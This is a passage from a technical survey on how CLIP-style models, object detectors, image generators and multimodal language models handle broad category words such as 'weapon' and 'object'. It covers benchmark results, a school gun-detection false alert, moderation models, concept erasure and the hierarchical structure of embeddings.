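These are CLIP's average precisions in percent. With one correct prompt among 100 wrong captions, a random order would score about 5%, so CLIP did no better than chance at preferring "a photo of a dog" to a detailed caption with a mistake. Texts much longer than ordinary captions also scored lower. CLIP's score for a text appears to depend on how closely the text resembles the captions in the training data as well as on whether it is true.

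"A photo of an object" is vaguer than "a photo of a dog", so it will probably score low even with pictures it describes correctly. A low score with a picture of a gun is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't count guns as objects. The evidence is stronger if pictures of mugs and teddy bears score much higher with the same text.

Training on such cases helps, though unevenly. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on short prompts and altered captions, its score for prompts naming one thing against altered captions rose from 4.5 to 29.1. On long descriptions, which were not in the fine-tuning data, it became slightly worse at rejecting captions of random pictures.

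Another approach is to accept that detail affects the score and make the effect consistent. In *HiMo-CLIP*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a fuller correct description should always match its picture more strongly than a partial one. They call this semantic monotonicity and fine-tuned CLIP to increase it.

For each batch of training texts, their method subtracts the average text embedding and finds the directions in which the texts differ most, keeping enough to account for 90% of the variance. It then rebuilds each text's embedding from those directions alone. In a batch of assorted vehicles, the rebuilt embedding might mostly keep the type of vehicle, while in a batch of similar trucks it might keep details such as tinted windows. The method then applies CLIP's usual contrastive loss to both the full embeddings and the rebuilt ones.

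To test the result, the researchers cut long captions into parts and added the parts back one at a time. In the two-step test, the full caption scored higher than its first half for 72.5% of captions under CLIP and 97.9% under HiMo-CLIP. In the three-step test, where both additions had to raise the score, the figures were 35.2% for CLIP and 64.2% for HiMo-CLIP. Guessing would give 50% on the two-step test and about 17% on the three-step test. Much of the improvement came from the training text, which averaged 144 words per picture. Fine-tuning on that text without the rebuilt embeddings reached 91.0% on the two-step test.

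These tests add detail by adding sentences, which isn't the same as replacing "object" with "gun". If the principle also held for single words, a picture of a gun would always score higher with "gun" than with "weapon", and higher with "weapon" than with "object". That is a sensible way to rank descriptions, but it would make it harder to tell from the scores which images a word covers, because each word would need its own cut-off.

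### Detectors with broader vocabularies

Detectors that accept any list of names have a similar weakness. *SHiNe* (Liu, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) tested one called Detic on the same pictures with narrow, intermediate and broad lists. Detic finds candidate regions in a picture and uses CLIP's text embeddings to label each with the closest name from the user's list. The table gives average precision in percent, counting only boxes that overlap the correct one by at least half. The last two columns show the effect of the paper's fix, also called SHiNe.

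| List | Names on it | Detic | With SHiNe, dataset's taxonomy | With SHiNe, taxonomy from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ("watermelon") | 200 | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.3 |
| Middling ("fruit") | 46 | 38.4 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| Broad ("food") | 15 | 24.7 | 42.2 | 30.2 |

Detic's score fell by more than 41 points when it had to choose between 15 broad names instead of 200 narrower ones, even though having fewer options should make the choice easier. On a second dataset, of plants and animals, its score ranged from 54.9 to 73.1 across six levels of breadth, with no steady trend. The labels in that dataset are scientific names, from "Cyprinus carpio" up to "Chordata", so a name's familiarity may matter as much as its breadth.

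SHiNe changes only the text. For "fruit", it would build sentences such as "a watermelon, which is a fruit, which is a food", one for each narrower category, and replace the embedding of the bare word with the average of their embeddings. The detector still compares each region with one vector per name, so it runs as fast as before.

This result is relevant to the objection that a single vector can't represent a broad category. On the broad list, moving the vector to a better position raised the score by 17.5 points without changing how the detector processes images, so part of the problem is the position of the bare word's embedding. But most of that gain depended on using the dataset's own taxonomy, which lists exactly the foods in the test. With a taxonomy written by a language model, the gain fell to 5.5 points.

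A single average may not be enough for the broadest categories. Liu and colleagues also sorted ImageNet pictures into just ten categories. CLIP was right 56.2% of the time with the bare names and 50.4% with SHiNe's averages. CHiLS, an earlier method that searches through the narrower labels for the best match, reached 73.8%. One would expect this pattern if the members of a very broad category were too scattered for their average to be close to most of them.

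Adding a hierarchy doesn't always help with narrow labels. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) applied CHiLS to CLIP on four datasets, using the main branches of decision trees as the broad categories. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on traffic signs, but it fell by 2.7 on COCO and by about 10 on both CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) and handwritten digits. A broad category is only useful as a first step if its name matches the pictures well, and some of these branches were awkward to put into words. The tree for digits, for instance, begins with the number of loops in the digit.

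### Asking for a picture of a broad word

One can also run the test in reverse by giving an image generator a broad word and checking what it draws. A generator asked for "a weapon" could fail by drawing something that isn't a weapon, or by drawing the same kind of weapon every time. *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy* (Baryshnikov and Ryabinin, 2023) measures these two failures separately.

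They took every WordNet category above ImageNet's 1,000 classes, generated 32 pictures for each with prompts like "An image of a dog", and ran an ImageNet classifier on the pictures. For a picture x, the classifier gives each class c a probability p(c|x). Let A(s) be the set of classes under the broad word s, and n the number of pictures.

In-Subtree Probability measures whether the pictures show members of the category. It is the total probability that the classifier gives to the word's members, averaged over the pictures:

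ISP(s) = (1/n) Σₓ Σ p(c|x), with the inner sum over all c in A(s).

Subtree Coverage Score measures how many kinds appear. For each picture, it keeps only the classes in A(s) and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, which gives a distribution pₛ(·|x). It then compares this with p̂ₛ, the average of those distributions over all the pictures:

SCS(s) = (1/n) Σₓ KL(pₛ(·|x) ‖ p̂ₛ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The score is high when each picture clearly shows one kind and different pictures show different kinds. It is zero when all the pictures show the same kind, because each distribution then equals the average.

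Suppose "weapon" covers only rifles and revolvers. A generator that draws 32 perfect revolvers has an In-Subtree Probability of 1 and a Subtree Coverage Score of 0. Another draws 8 revolvers, 8 rifles and 16 mugs, so its In-Subtree Probability is 0.5. If the classifier gives each mug equal probabilities of being a rifle and a revolver, the Subtree Coverage Score is half of ln 2, or about 0.35. The second generator scores higher on coverage even though half its pictures are mugs, because the rescaling discards the evidence that they aren't weapons.

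These are the results for the full hierarchy, averaged over categories and divided by the highest possible value:

| Generator | In-Subtree Probability | Subtree Coverage Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Latent Diffusion | 0.217 | 0.182 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.329 | 0.256 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.297 | 0.233 |
| unCLIP (open version) | 0.352 | 0.194 |

The open version of unCLIP drew members of the requested category most reliably, but had the second-lowest coverage. Similarly, people who compared its pictures with those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 preferred unCLIP's match to the prompt in 49.1% of comparisons, but its variety in only 26.8%.

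Part of this trade-off comes from a setting called guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. Stronger guidance generally raised In-Subtree Probability and lowered coverage, presumably because it pushes the pictures towards the most typical examples. Coverage can also be low for a single category. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only one variety of Belgian sheepdog, the groenendael, although ImageNet has two.

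The classifier has only 1,000 classes, so a good picture of a weapon outside those classes can count as a failure. An In-Subtree Probability of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that only a third of the pictures were right. Some prompts, such as "convertible" and "landing", were also ambiguous, and the generators had learned only one of the meanings. All five generators are from 2021 and 2022, so their scores are of historical interest, but the two measures would work just as well on newer generators. For a word as broad as "object", only coverage would be informative, because almost anything a generator draws is an object.

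Baryshnikov and Ryabinin conclude that word frequency in captions can't alone account for how well an image generator handles a broad word. For Latent Diffusion, a word's frequency had a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.29 with In-Subtree Probability on the two web collections closest to the model's training data. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, there was no significant correlation. Its In-Subtree Probability correlated more strongly, at 0.40, with the similarity between the broad word and its narrower members in CLIP's text encoder.

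### Correct answers that are too general

Models that answer in text often have the opposite problem of choosing a broad word when a narrow one would be more useful. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of these models on ten datasets by asking "What type of object is in this image?" without giving them a list of answers.

Scoring free-form answers is difficult because "sofa" is right when the label says "couch", and "dog" is right but incomplete when the label says "pug". The researchers used four measures. The simplest checks whether the exact label appears in the answer. In another, a language model judges whether the answer fits the label. The other two compare the label's text embedding with that of the whole answer or of its closest part.

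Some answers are correct but too general, and the measures disagree on them. On photographs of cars and aircraft, where the labels are specific models, the judge accepted 76.7% of the answers from LLaVA-OV 7B, but the exact label appeared in 0.0% of them. For a caprese salad, the judge accepted "food" and rejected "creamy sauce", although "creamy sauce" was closer to the label in embedding space.

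*Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) measured the habit more directly. A language model sorted the answers into six types, from wrong to more specific than the label. "Dog" for a samoyed counts as generic, while "warbler" for a golden-winged warbler counts as less specific. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave generic and wrong answers.

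| Version | Flowers, food and pets: generic | Flowers, food and pets: wrong | Cars and aircraft: generic | Cars and aircraft: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 39.4% | 15.4% | 74.5% | 8.1% |
| Prompt adds "Be specific" | 22.4% | 16.8% | 45.6% | 11.0% |
| After training with SpeciaRL | 10.7% | 15.2% | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Best of 64 answers | 18.7% | 1.6% | 24.6% | 0.2% |

Angheben and colleagues think the last row shows that the model has learned the narrower names but doesn't reliably use them. That row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge has the label and picks the best of 64 attempts, so lucky guesses count as knowledge.

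Their training method, SpeciaRL, provides a better argument. The model answers ten times for each picture, and an answer earns a reward if it is at least as specific as the best of the ten. "Bird" therefore earns a reward when the model can't do better, but not when another of its answers names the right species. The model was trained on 3,000 photographs of birds, which can't have taught it much about cars or aircraft, yet its exact answers on cars and aircraft rose from 3.9% to 25.2%, and slightly less specific ones from 12.8% to 54.2%. Wrong answers also rose, from 8.1% to 14.5%, so a general answer is sometimes the safer choice when a model isn't sure.

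The researchers suspect that models give generic answers because generic concepts are far more frequent than specific ones in the training data. This can be consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that captions favour fairly fine concepts, because "generic" means different things in the two studies. "Car" is generic compared with the make, model and year that the car dataset requires, but quite specific compared with "vehicle" or "object", so captions that mostly use "car" would produce both results.

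Results in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) suggest that open-ended naming is less of a handicap for ordinary categories. Half the models did better on ImageNet when they described the picture freely than when they chose from the full list of names. A text-embedding search matched each free description to the nearest class. Qwen3-VL scored 68.7% with free descriptions and 63.9% with the list, while InternVL3.5 scored 59.2% and 64.1%. Qwen3-VL's descriptions must often have been more specific than "dog", since that word alone would usually be matched to the wrong breed.

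Very fine distinctions are still harder for models than broad ones. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) includes true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about birds and other wildlife at several levels of a taxonomy. Accuracy fell as the categories became finer for every model tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash, and at the finest level the models had difficulty separating closely related species. This is consistent with CLIP's trouble with broad labels, because telling two similar species apart is harder than telling a bird from a fish, however well a model has learned the words. Xu and colleagues avoided comparing levels directly for the same reason.

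## What goes wrong when a broad word covers too much or too little?

A security system that looks for a "weapon" can flag a toy pistol or a snack bag if the word covers too much, or detect rifles and knives but miss a crossbow if it covers too little. Labels for a model's internal features can also be too broad or too narrow, but errors in an alarm or a robot have direct consequences.

Changing the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower cut-off might include the crossbow, but it will also include more snack bags. Sometimes no cut-off works. In the earlier example, a mug scored higher than a knife for the word "weapon", so any cut-off that includes the knife also includes the mug.

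### Why false alerts outnumber real ones

Weapons are rare, so even a small over-reach produces mostly false alerts. Let p be the share of items that are weapons, h the share of weapons that the system flags, and f the share of harmless items that it flags. The share of alerts that are correct is then

hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a million items pass a school district's cameras, and ten of them are weapons. These invented figures compare a wide scope with a narrow one:

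| Scope of "weapon" | Weapons flagged | Weapons missed | Harmless items flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide (f = 0.1%) | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Narrow (f = 0.01%) | 7 | 3 | 100 | 6.5% |

With the narrow scope, the system misses three of the ten weapons, and more than nine in ten of its alerts are still wrong. To catch all ten weapons and have half its alerts be correct, it could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless items.

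Common lookalikes matter most. If 20,000 of the million items are snack bags and the scope includes 1% of them, they alone cause 200 false alerts. A missed crossbow causes no alert, so staff who adjust a system by reviewing its alerts see the false alerts but not the misses, and they may narrow the scope without noticing what the system now misses.

A model with a high benchmark score can still produce many false alerts. *SingGuard* (2026), by a team at Ant Group, presents a family of moderation models, the best of which scored 0.9765 on a set of weapon images. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of alerts that are correct). If half the test images showed weapons and the model missed weapons as often as it raised false alerts, it would wrongly flag 2.35% of harmless images. At that rate, the district would get about 23,500 false alerts for its ten weapons.

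### The Kenwood High School alert

On October 20, 2025, a gun-detection system flagged Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who was holding a bag of crisps. Police arrived 19 minutes later and drew their guns on him, The Baltimore Banner reported. The system, Omnilert, searches footage from ordinary security cameras for objects that resemble firearms, as Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* The case shows the harm a misplaced category boundary can cause, but because the category here is the narrow one "gun", it doesn't show how a vision-language model interprets "weapon".

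A company spokesperson blamed the classification error on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the bag alone had not caused the alert, which came from the student's hand movement, "including its position and angle". The student was holding something near his hip, at an angle, that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. A category of "gun" that depends partly on how people hold guns will also include other things held the same way.

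The students allege in their complaint that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If so, that number poorly reflected the actual chance. A model trained on pictures in which guns are common will overestimate the probability in a place where almost nobody carries one, unless someone corrects for the difference.

The human response was a separate failure. Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the alert and passed it on. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the system issued the alert at 7:04 p.m., and school safety staff and a police representative had caught the classification error and cancelled the alert by 7:06. But at 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. The principal told investigators that they had not noticed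 the cancellation until after police had cleared the grounds. The inspector general found that users could miss the cancellation message if they enlarged the image on a phone.

Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers on November 17, 2026. According to the complaint, as summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the students' allegation that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review.

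The students also allege that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. According to the inspector general's more specific figures, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that then reached the schools required a call to police. If both figures describe the same stream of flags, fewer than 4 in 10,000 flagged objects required such a call, as one would expect when the target is rare. But Matthews points out that an alert that needed no police wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some involved replica weapons. A school may well want to know about a replica, so what the software should flag depends on what the alert is for.

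Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over an alleged miss. A student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville alleges that the system was running but failed to detect the handgun before the shooting began. The student also says the company did not adequately disclose limits related to camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility. No court has established these claims. If one of those limits was the cause, a broader definition of "gun" might not have helped.

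### Instructions and rules in broad words

People give instructions in broad words because they can't list everything that might turn up. "Put the toys away" covers a toy bought yesterday, and "never hand a child a dangerous object" covers hazards the rule's author never thought of. How a model carries out either instruction depends on which things it classifies as toys or dangerous objects. A robot that doesn't classify a glue gun as dangerous could apply the rule to everything it does classify that way and still hand a child a glue gun.

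*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) argues that rules in ordinary language suit the governance of robots because people can read and change them. Its best set of rules, which a model generated, brought robots' "brains" to an alignment rate of 84.3% on the paper's benchmark, higher than rules written by people.

Robot tests already include some broad words. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) mixes commands such as "pick up the toy bear" with "pick up the round object", and *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) includes "pick up the utensil". These commands are easier than "put the toys away" because the robot has to find only one suitable item. If there were ten toys on the floor and the robot had a 95% chance of recognising each one independently, it would recognise all ten only about 60% of the time. A rule against touching dangerous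 objects is just as hard to follow, because the robot can break it by missing a single hazard.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested whether models apply a rule about a robot to everything in a picture. Each of 164 generated images came with a rule, for example that the robot can't lift anything over 20 kg, and a request to point to the items that met it. Every image contained at least one item that broke the rule, and a response counted as a violation if any of its points landed on such an item. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75% for models available in September 2025.

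Those rates overstate how often the models misjudged what a rule covered. In one example, an untrained version of the researchers' model correctly identified a smoking rope as too hot to touch, then pointed to it because it thought the task was to find violations. The rules also mostly name properties that are hard to judge from a picture, such as weight and heat, rather than categories such as "toy". The measure doesn't capture excessive caution either, since a model that points to nothing never commits a violation.

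Training the model to go through the items one by one helped. Jindal and colleagues used 200 examples in which the reasoning listed every object, marked whether each one satisfied the rule, and only then gave the points. Their trained model had a lower violation rate than any of the major models, and its pointing accuracy barely changed. Models may therefore struggle with broad rules partly because they don't check every item unless something makes them.

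In image moderation, a broad question can miss violations that a check against specific rules catches. For *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated about 700 images that broke one of 14 specific rules and about 700 that narrowly complied. When asked only whether an image showed content "not appropriate for public viewing", InternVL2-76B, a model that answers in text, caught 62.6% of the violations. It caught 95.9% with the researchers' method, CLUE, which checks one rule at a time and splits it into simpler conditions. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about what is appropriate, not from failure to recognize what an image shows. For instance, the rules ban any picture of a person taking a shower, which many people would find acceptable.

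The researchers also compared two wordings of a rule about how people in swimwear may pose. Accuracy was 74% when the rule banned a "suggestive" pose and 98% when it set a maximum angle between the legs. The second wording is easier to apply partly because it changes the rule, allowing suggestive poses below the maximum angle and banning innocent ones above it. The model makes fewer errors applying this version, but the rule may be further from what its author wanted.

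CLUE also uses a contrastive model, CLIP, in a way that could cause it to miss violations of broad rules. To save time, it first computes CLIP's cosine similarity between the image and each rule, and skips any rule that scores below 0.22. In a test with specific rules, this removed 67% of the rules while keeping 96.6% of those that an image had broken. But CLIP tends to give vague texts low scores even when they are true, so a rule such as "no dangerous objects" might be skipped before the larger model could check it.

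### Training on a fixed list instead

A developer could avoid the problem by fine-tuning a model on a fixed list of narrow classes, such as pistols, rifles and knives, and never asking it about "weapons". This has a good deal in its favour. The classes have clear examples, developers can measure the errors for each one, and detectors often lose accuracy when their vocabulary becomes broader. Specialised training on moderation categories also gave the best results on *SingGuard*'s weapon images, though not every moderation model did well:

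| Model | Type | F1 on weapon images |
|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-4B | Moderation | 0.977 |
| LlavaGuard | Moderation | 0.916 |
| GPT-5.1 | General | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.836 |
| LlamaGuard4 | Moderation | 0.663 |
| LlamaGuard3-Vision | Moderation | 0.003 |

LlamaGuard3-Vision scored 0.828 on sexual images, so it can moderate some pictures. Its near-zero score on weapons may reflect the policy it was trained on as much as its ability to recognize them, because not every policy classifies a picture of a gun as unsafe.

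A narrow list fails when something falls outside it. A version of LlavaGuard, the runner-up on weapons, caught only 26.1% of the violations in Wang and colleagues' test, which uses different rules from those it was trained on. CLUE caught 93.6% with the same underlying model and no fine-tuning. Similarly, a detector trained on pistols, rifles and knives will either miss a crossbow or mistake it for something on the list. A narrow list doesn't prevent false alarms either, since the Kenwood system was looking only for guns.

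Some newer moderation models try to keep the benefits of training without being tied to a fixed list. SingGuard takes the rules as part of its input, and its training data include the same content under different rules. Narrowing a rule or adding an exemption can change the label from "unsafe" to "safe", and widening the rule can do the reverse, so the model can't rely on the content alone. *Shieldstral* (2026) similarly pairs content with policies it breaks and policies it doesn't. On 2,000 examples with changed rules, SingGuard was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Guessing would give 50%, so applying a changed rule is still much harder for these models than recognising a familiar category.

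### Removing concepts from image generators

Developers also have to decide what a word covers when they remove a concept from an image generator, for example to stop it from drawing a particular celebrity. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) found in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that removing a broad concept often left narrower kinds of it intact.

Removing many narrow concepts can also damage the broad concept that covers them. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that erasing enough celebrities from a generator makes it worse at drawing a "person", because the removals also suppress features that all people share. Most earlier methods also train a separate set of parameters for each concept, so the amount of training grows with the number of concepts removed.

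Tu and colleagues deal with both problems with a hierarchy. A language model groups the unwanted concepts under shared parents, so that "macaw" and "bald eagle" go under "bird". Each group needs only one set of new parameters. During training, a separate model marks the part of each picture that shows the unwanted concept. One part of the training objective reduces the attention between the concept's name and the marked area, and the other preserves the generator's normal behaviour everywhere else.

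The parent's protection comes from how the new parameters enter the network. In a layer with weights W and input h, the output becomes

o = Wh + ABh,

where training changes A but leaves B fixed. The researchers choose B so that it gives zero for the directions that matter to the parent. In a toy version with two-number inputs, let the first number stand for what all birds share and the second for what sets macaws apart. "Bird" is (1, 0), "macaw" is (1, 1), and B simply reads off the second number. Bh is then 0 for "bird" and 1 for "macaw", so no change to A can affect how the layer handles "bird", while "macaw" remains open to suppression.

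Real concepts often overlap. If part of what makes a macaw recognisable lies in the directions reserved for "bird", this method can't remove that part. Even so, when Tu and colleagues removed celebrities, objects and pornographic content together, they balanced removal and image quality better than earlier methods did. The design suits a developer who wants to remove certain birds and keep the rest. It doesn't suit someone who wants a generator to draw no weapons at all, because it would protect the broad concept "weapon", and the generator could still draw any weapon missing from the list.

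## Where does a broad word sit among its members in the embedding space?

Suppressing "macaw" while protecting "bird" works only if a model represents what all birds share separately from what distinguishes macaws. In a contrastive model such as CLIP, that depends on the relative positions of the vectors for broad and narrow words. CLIP is trained to match pictures with texts, and this objective contains no taxonomy. If "weapon" is close to "gun" and "knife" and far from "teddy bear", that arrangement must come from the training data or the encoders.

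### Measuring the arrangement

Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, propose a test called Hierarchical Angular Separation (HAS). A set of concept vectors passes if every broad concept is more similar to each of its descendants (the concepts below it in the taxonomy) than to any concept on another branch. For a broad concept u, any descendant v and any off-branch concept w, this means

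cos(h_u, h_v) > cos(h_u, h_w),

where h is a concept's vector. Ancestors don't count as off-branch, so the similarity between "weapon" and "object" plays no part in the test for "weapon".

Real vectors rarely pass completely, so the researchers also define a violation percentage. It is the share of off-branch concepts that are at least as similar to the broad concept as its least similar descendant is. These invented similarities show how it works:

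| Concept | Kind of weapon? | Similarity with "weapon" |
|---|---|---|
| Gun | Yes | 0.80 |
| Toy gun | No | 0.70 |
| Knife | Yes | 0.62 |
| Toy | No | 0.45 |
| Doll | No | 0.42 |
| Teddy bear | No | 0.40 |

The least similar weapon is the knife, at 0.62. One of the four off-branch concepts, the toy gun, exceeds that, so the violation percentage is 25%.

Nguyen and colleagues set the threshold using the 95th percentile of the angles between the broad concept and its descendants, rather than the least similar descendant, because a single odd descendant could make a whole category look bad. In the example, this moves the threshold only from 0.62 to about 0.63, and the violation stays at 25%. In a category with 40 descendants, the two farthest are ignored. This is sensible for a noisy taxonomy, but "weapon" could get a perfect score even if a crossbow lay far outside its range.

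### Pictures have a rough taxonomy before any training

One can get a vector for a concept by embedding its name or by averaging the vectors of its pictures. With the second method, the vector for "weapon" is the average over pictures of guns, knives and so on, and the word itself isn't used.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the second method to ImageNet's training pictures, using WordNet as the taxonomy. As a control, they kept the tree's shape but moved the classes to random places in it, so one branch might hold a pug, a teapot and a canoe.

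| Representation of the pictures | Mean violation | Mean violation, shuffled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.51% | 50.95% |
| Untrained CLIP image encoder | 27.88% | 56.80% |
| Trained CLIP image encoder | 2.95% | 32.93% |
| Random vectors | 76.02% | 76.33% |

The control is needed because an average tends to lie close to the items averaged. This is probably why trained CLIP reaches 32.93% even on a meaningless tree, so only the improvement beyond that should be attributed to the real tree. The improvement is large for trained CLIP, but raw pixels also do much better on the real tree than on a shuffled one. This may be because related things often share colours and settings, as fish do when photographed in water, though Nguyen and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

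Using the same pictures in the averages for "weapon" and "gun" would bias the comparison, because the pictures' random quirks make the two averages look alike. With shared pictures, random noise had a violation percentage of only 1.19%, better than trained CLIP. Nguyen and colleagues therefore split each class's pictures into two halves and compared broad concepts from the first half with other concepts from the second. The violation percentage for random noise then rose to 76%, while trained CLIP's barely changed. The pattern also held on a separate taxonomy of birds, where trained CLIP scored 3.8%, compared with 41.2% for the shuffled tree.

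A mean violation of 2.95% still amounts to about 40 intruders per broad concept, because each of the 375 broad concepts in the test has about 1,350 off-branch concepts on average. If "weapon" had a dozen descendants and an average number of intruders, it would have more intruders than descendants.

### Words acquire the taxonomy in training

To test the text encoders, Nguyen and colleagues embedded the concepts' names. An untrained text encoder had high violation percentages throughout the tree. Two trained versions of CLIP, one from OpenAI and one trained on an open dataset, had low percentages at every depth, and SigLIP 2 differed from its untrained counterpart in the same way. An untrained text encoder has not learned to place "weapon" near "gun", whereas pictures of related things already have something in common.

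This is compatible with the finding by Xu and colleagues that CLIP ranks pictures poorly when given a broad word. The text-side test compares words only with other words, and the text "weapon" can be closer to "gun" than to "mug" without being closer to pictures of guns than to pictures of mugs. The image-side test compares averages of many pictures, while Xu and colleagues ranked pictures one at a time. Individual pictures of knives may be scattered widely even when their average is in a suitable place.

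### How captions could pass the taxonomy on

Nguyen and colleagues explain the positions of the text vectors by how people caption pictures. A photograph of a labrador may be captioned "labrador", "dog" or "animal". The pictures captioned "dog" therefore include labradors, corgis and other breeds, and the average of their image vectors lies near the middle of the dogs. Training moves each text vector towards the vectors of the pictures it accompanies, so "dog" moves towards the middle of the dogs and "animal" towards the middle of the animals. If those averages already form a rough tree, the words will form a similar one.

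To prove a version of this, the researchers simplify the training. The image vectors stay fixed and only the text vectors change. Each word has its own free vector, with no text encoder connecting it to other words. A penalty on long vectors, with strength λ, replaces CLIP's rule that every vector has length 1.

They also make several assumptions about the data:

- Each picture's vector is the typical vector for its narrowest class plus random noise, and every such class has the same number of pictures.
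- Each caption names the picture's narrowest class or something above it.
- The pictures captioned with a given word come equally from all the narrowest classes below it.
- The typical vector for a broad concept is exactly the average of those for the narrowest classes below it.

With a simplified, linear form of the contrastive loss, there is then exactly one best set of text vectors. Leaving out the noise, the vector for any word k except the one at the top of the tree is

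a_k = (cN_k/λ)(μ_k − ξ_k μ_root).

Here μ_k is the typical image vector for k, μ_root is the average over all pictures, and N_k is the number of captions that use k. If there are N pictures and M words, the two remaining quantities are

c = 1 + 1/(2(M − 1)) + 1/(2(N − 1)),

ξ_k = N[1/(2(M − 1)) + N_k/(2(N − 1))] / (cN_k).

With many pictures and words, c is almost 1 and ξ_k is close to (1 + (N/M)/N_k)/2, where N/M is the average number of captions per word. Training therefore subtracts the overall average picture about once for a word of average frequency, only about half of it for a very common word, and possibly several times over for a rare word. With ImageNet's class sizes and captions spread evenly over the levels, ξ_k ranged from 0.50 to 8.54.

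In a simplified example with two-number vectors, let the average picture be (2, 0), the average weapon picture (2, 1) and the average toy picture (2, −1). The first number represents something all the pictures share. If both words have average frequency, the text vector for "weapon" points in the direction (0, 1) and the one for "toy" in the direction (0, −1). Subtracting the average picture removes the shared part, so each word's vector points toward what distinguishes its pictures from the rest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this subtraction could also explain the "modality gap", the tendency of CLIP's text and image vectors to occupy separate regions.

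Subtracting a multiple of the average picture can change which concepts are closest, so the researchers prove only an upper limit. For each broad concept, the percentage of violations on the text side is at most the percentage of violations and near-violations on the image side, where "near" depends on the size of the noise and the subtracted part. They prove a similar result for CLIP's actual loss, provided λ is large enough.

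### Does the account fit real embeddings?

The proof requires the subtracted part to be small compared with the concept vectors. This condition fails for all three sets of real image vectors that Nguyen and colleagues checked, so the theorem guarantees nothing about those sets. The formula still applies, and the researchers used it to compute the best text vectors for those images.

| Source of the image vectors | Violation among pictures | Violation among computed text vectors | Same, with broad captions shuffled |
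|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 25.55% | 27.11% | 61.63% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 2.95% | 9.58% | 54.06% |
| OpenCLIP | 2.42% | 8.35% | 54.17% |

Much of the order survives, though the violation percentage more than triples for the two trained encoders. It survives partly because every word shifts along the same line, so the shifts largely cancel when one compares similarities. The proof must cover shifts in the worst possible directions.

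For the last column, the researchers moved the broad captions to random pictures without changing how often each word was used. This destroyed most of the order, so word frequency can't explain it, and the words have to appear with the right pictures.

The researchers also trained both of CLIP's encoders from scratch on ImageNet with three kinds of captions. The text vectors had the fewest violations, from the first epoch onwards, when the captions came from all levels of the taxonomy. Violations fell less when the captions gave only the narrowest names, and stayed high when the broad names were shuffled among pictures. These results are better evidence for the account than the theorem, because the two encoders were trained together, as they are in CLIP.

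These captions were much more regular than web captions. Each was a template filled with one name from the taxonomy, and every level on the image's path through the tree was equally likely to be used. People writing captions on the web prefer some levels to others, which may help explain CLIP's uneven accuracy on broad words.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, in their theory, all words that never appear in captions get identical vectors. If neither "crossbow" nor "teapot" appeared, "weapon" would be equally similar to both. A real text encoder could tell such words apart because it builds vectors from pieces of words and from context, but the result shows that a tree-like arrangement among the pictures isn't enough to do so.

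### What happens to a word that covers everything

The violation percentage is not useful for the word at the top of the tree, because every other concept is its descendant and there are no concepts outside its branch to compare. The main theorems also exclude this word. However, the top of the tree is the most relevant case for "object", which covers nearly everything in ImageNet.

An intermediate formula in the proof does apply to the top word, as long as it appears in at least one caption. Suppose that its captions are spread evenly over all the pictures, so that the average picture captioned "object" is the same as the average picture overall, written z̄. The formula then reduces to

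a_object = (M·N_object − N) / (2(M − 1)λ) · z̄.

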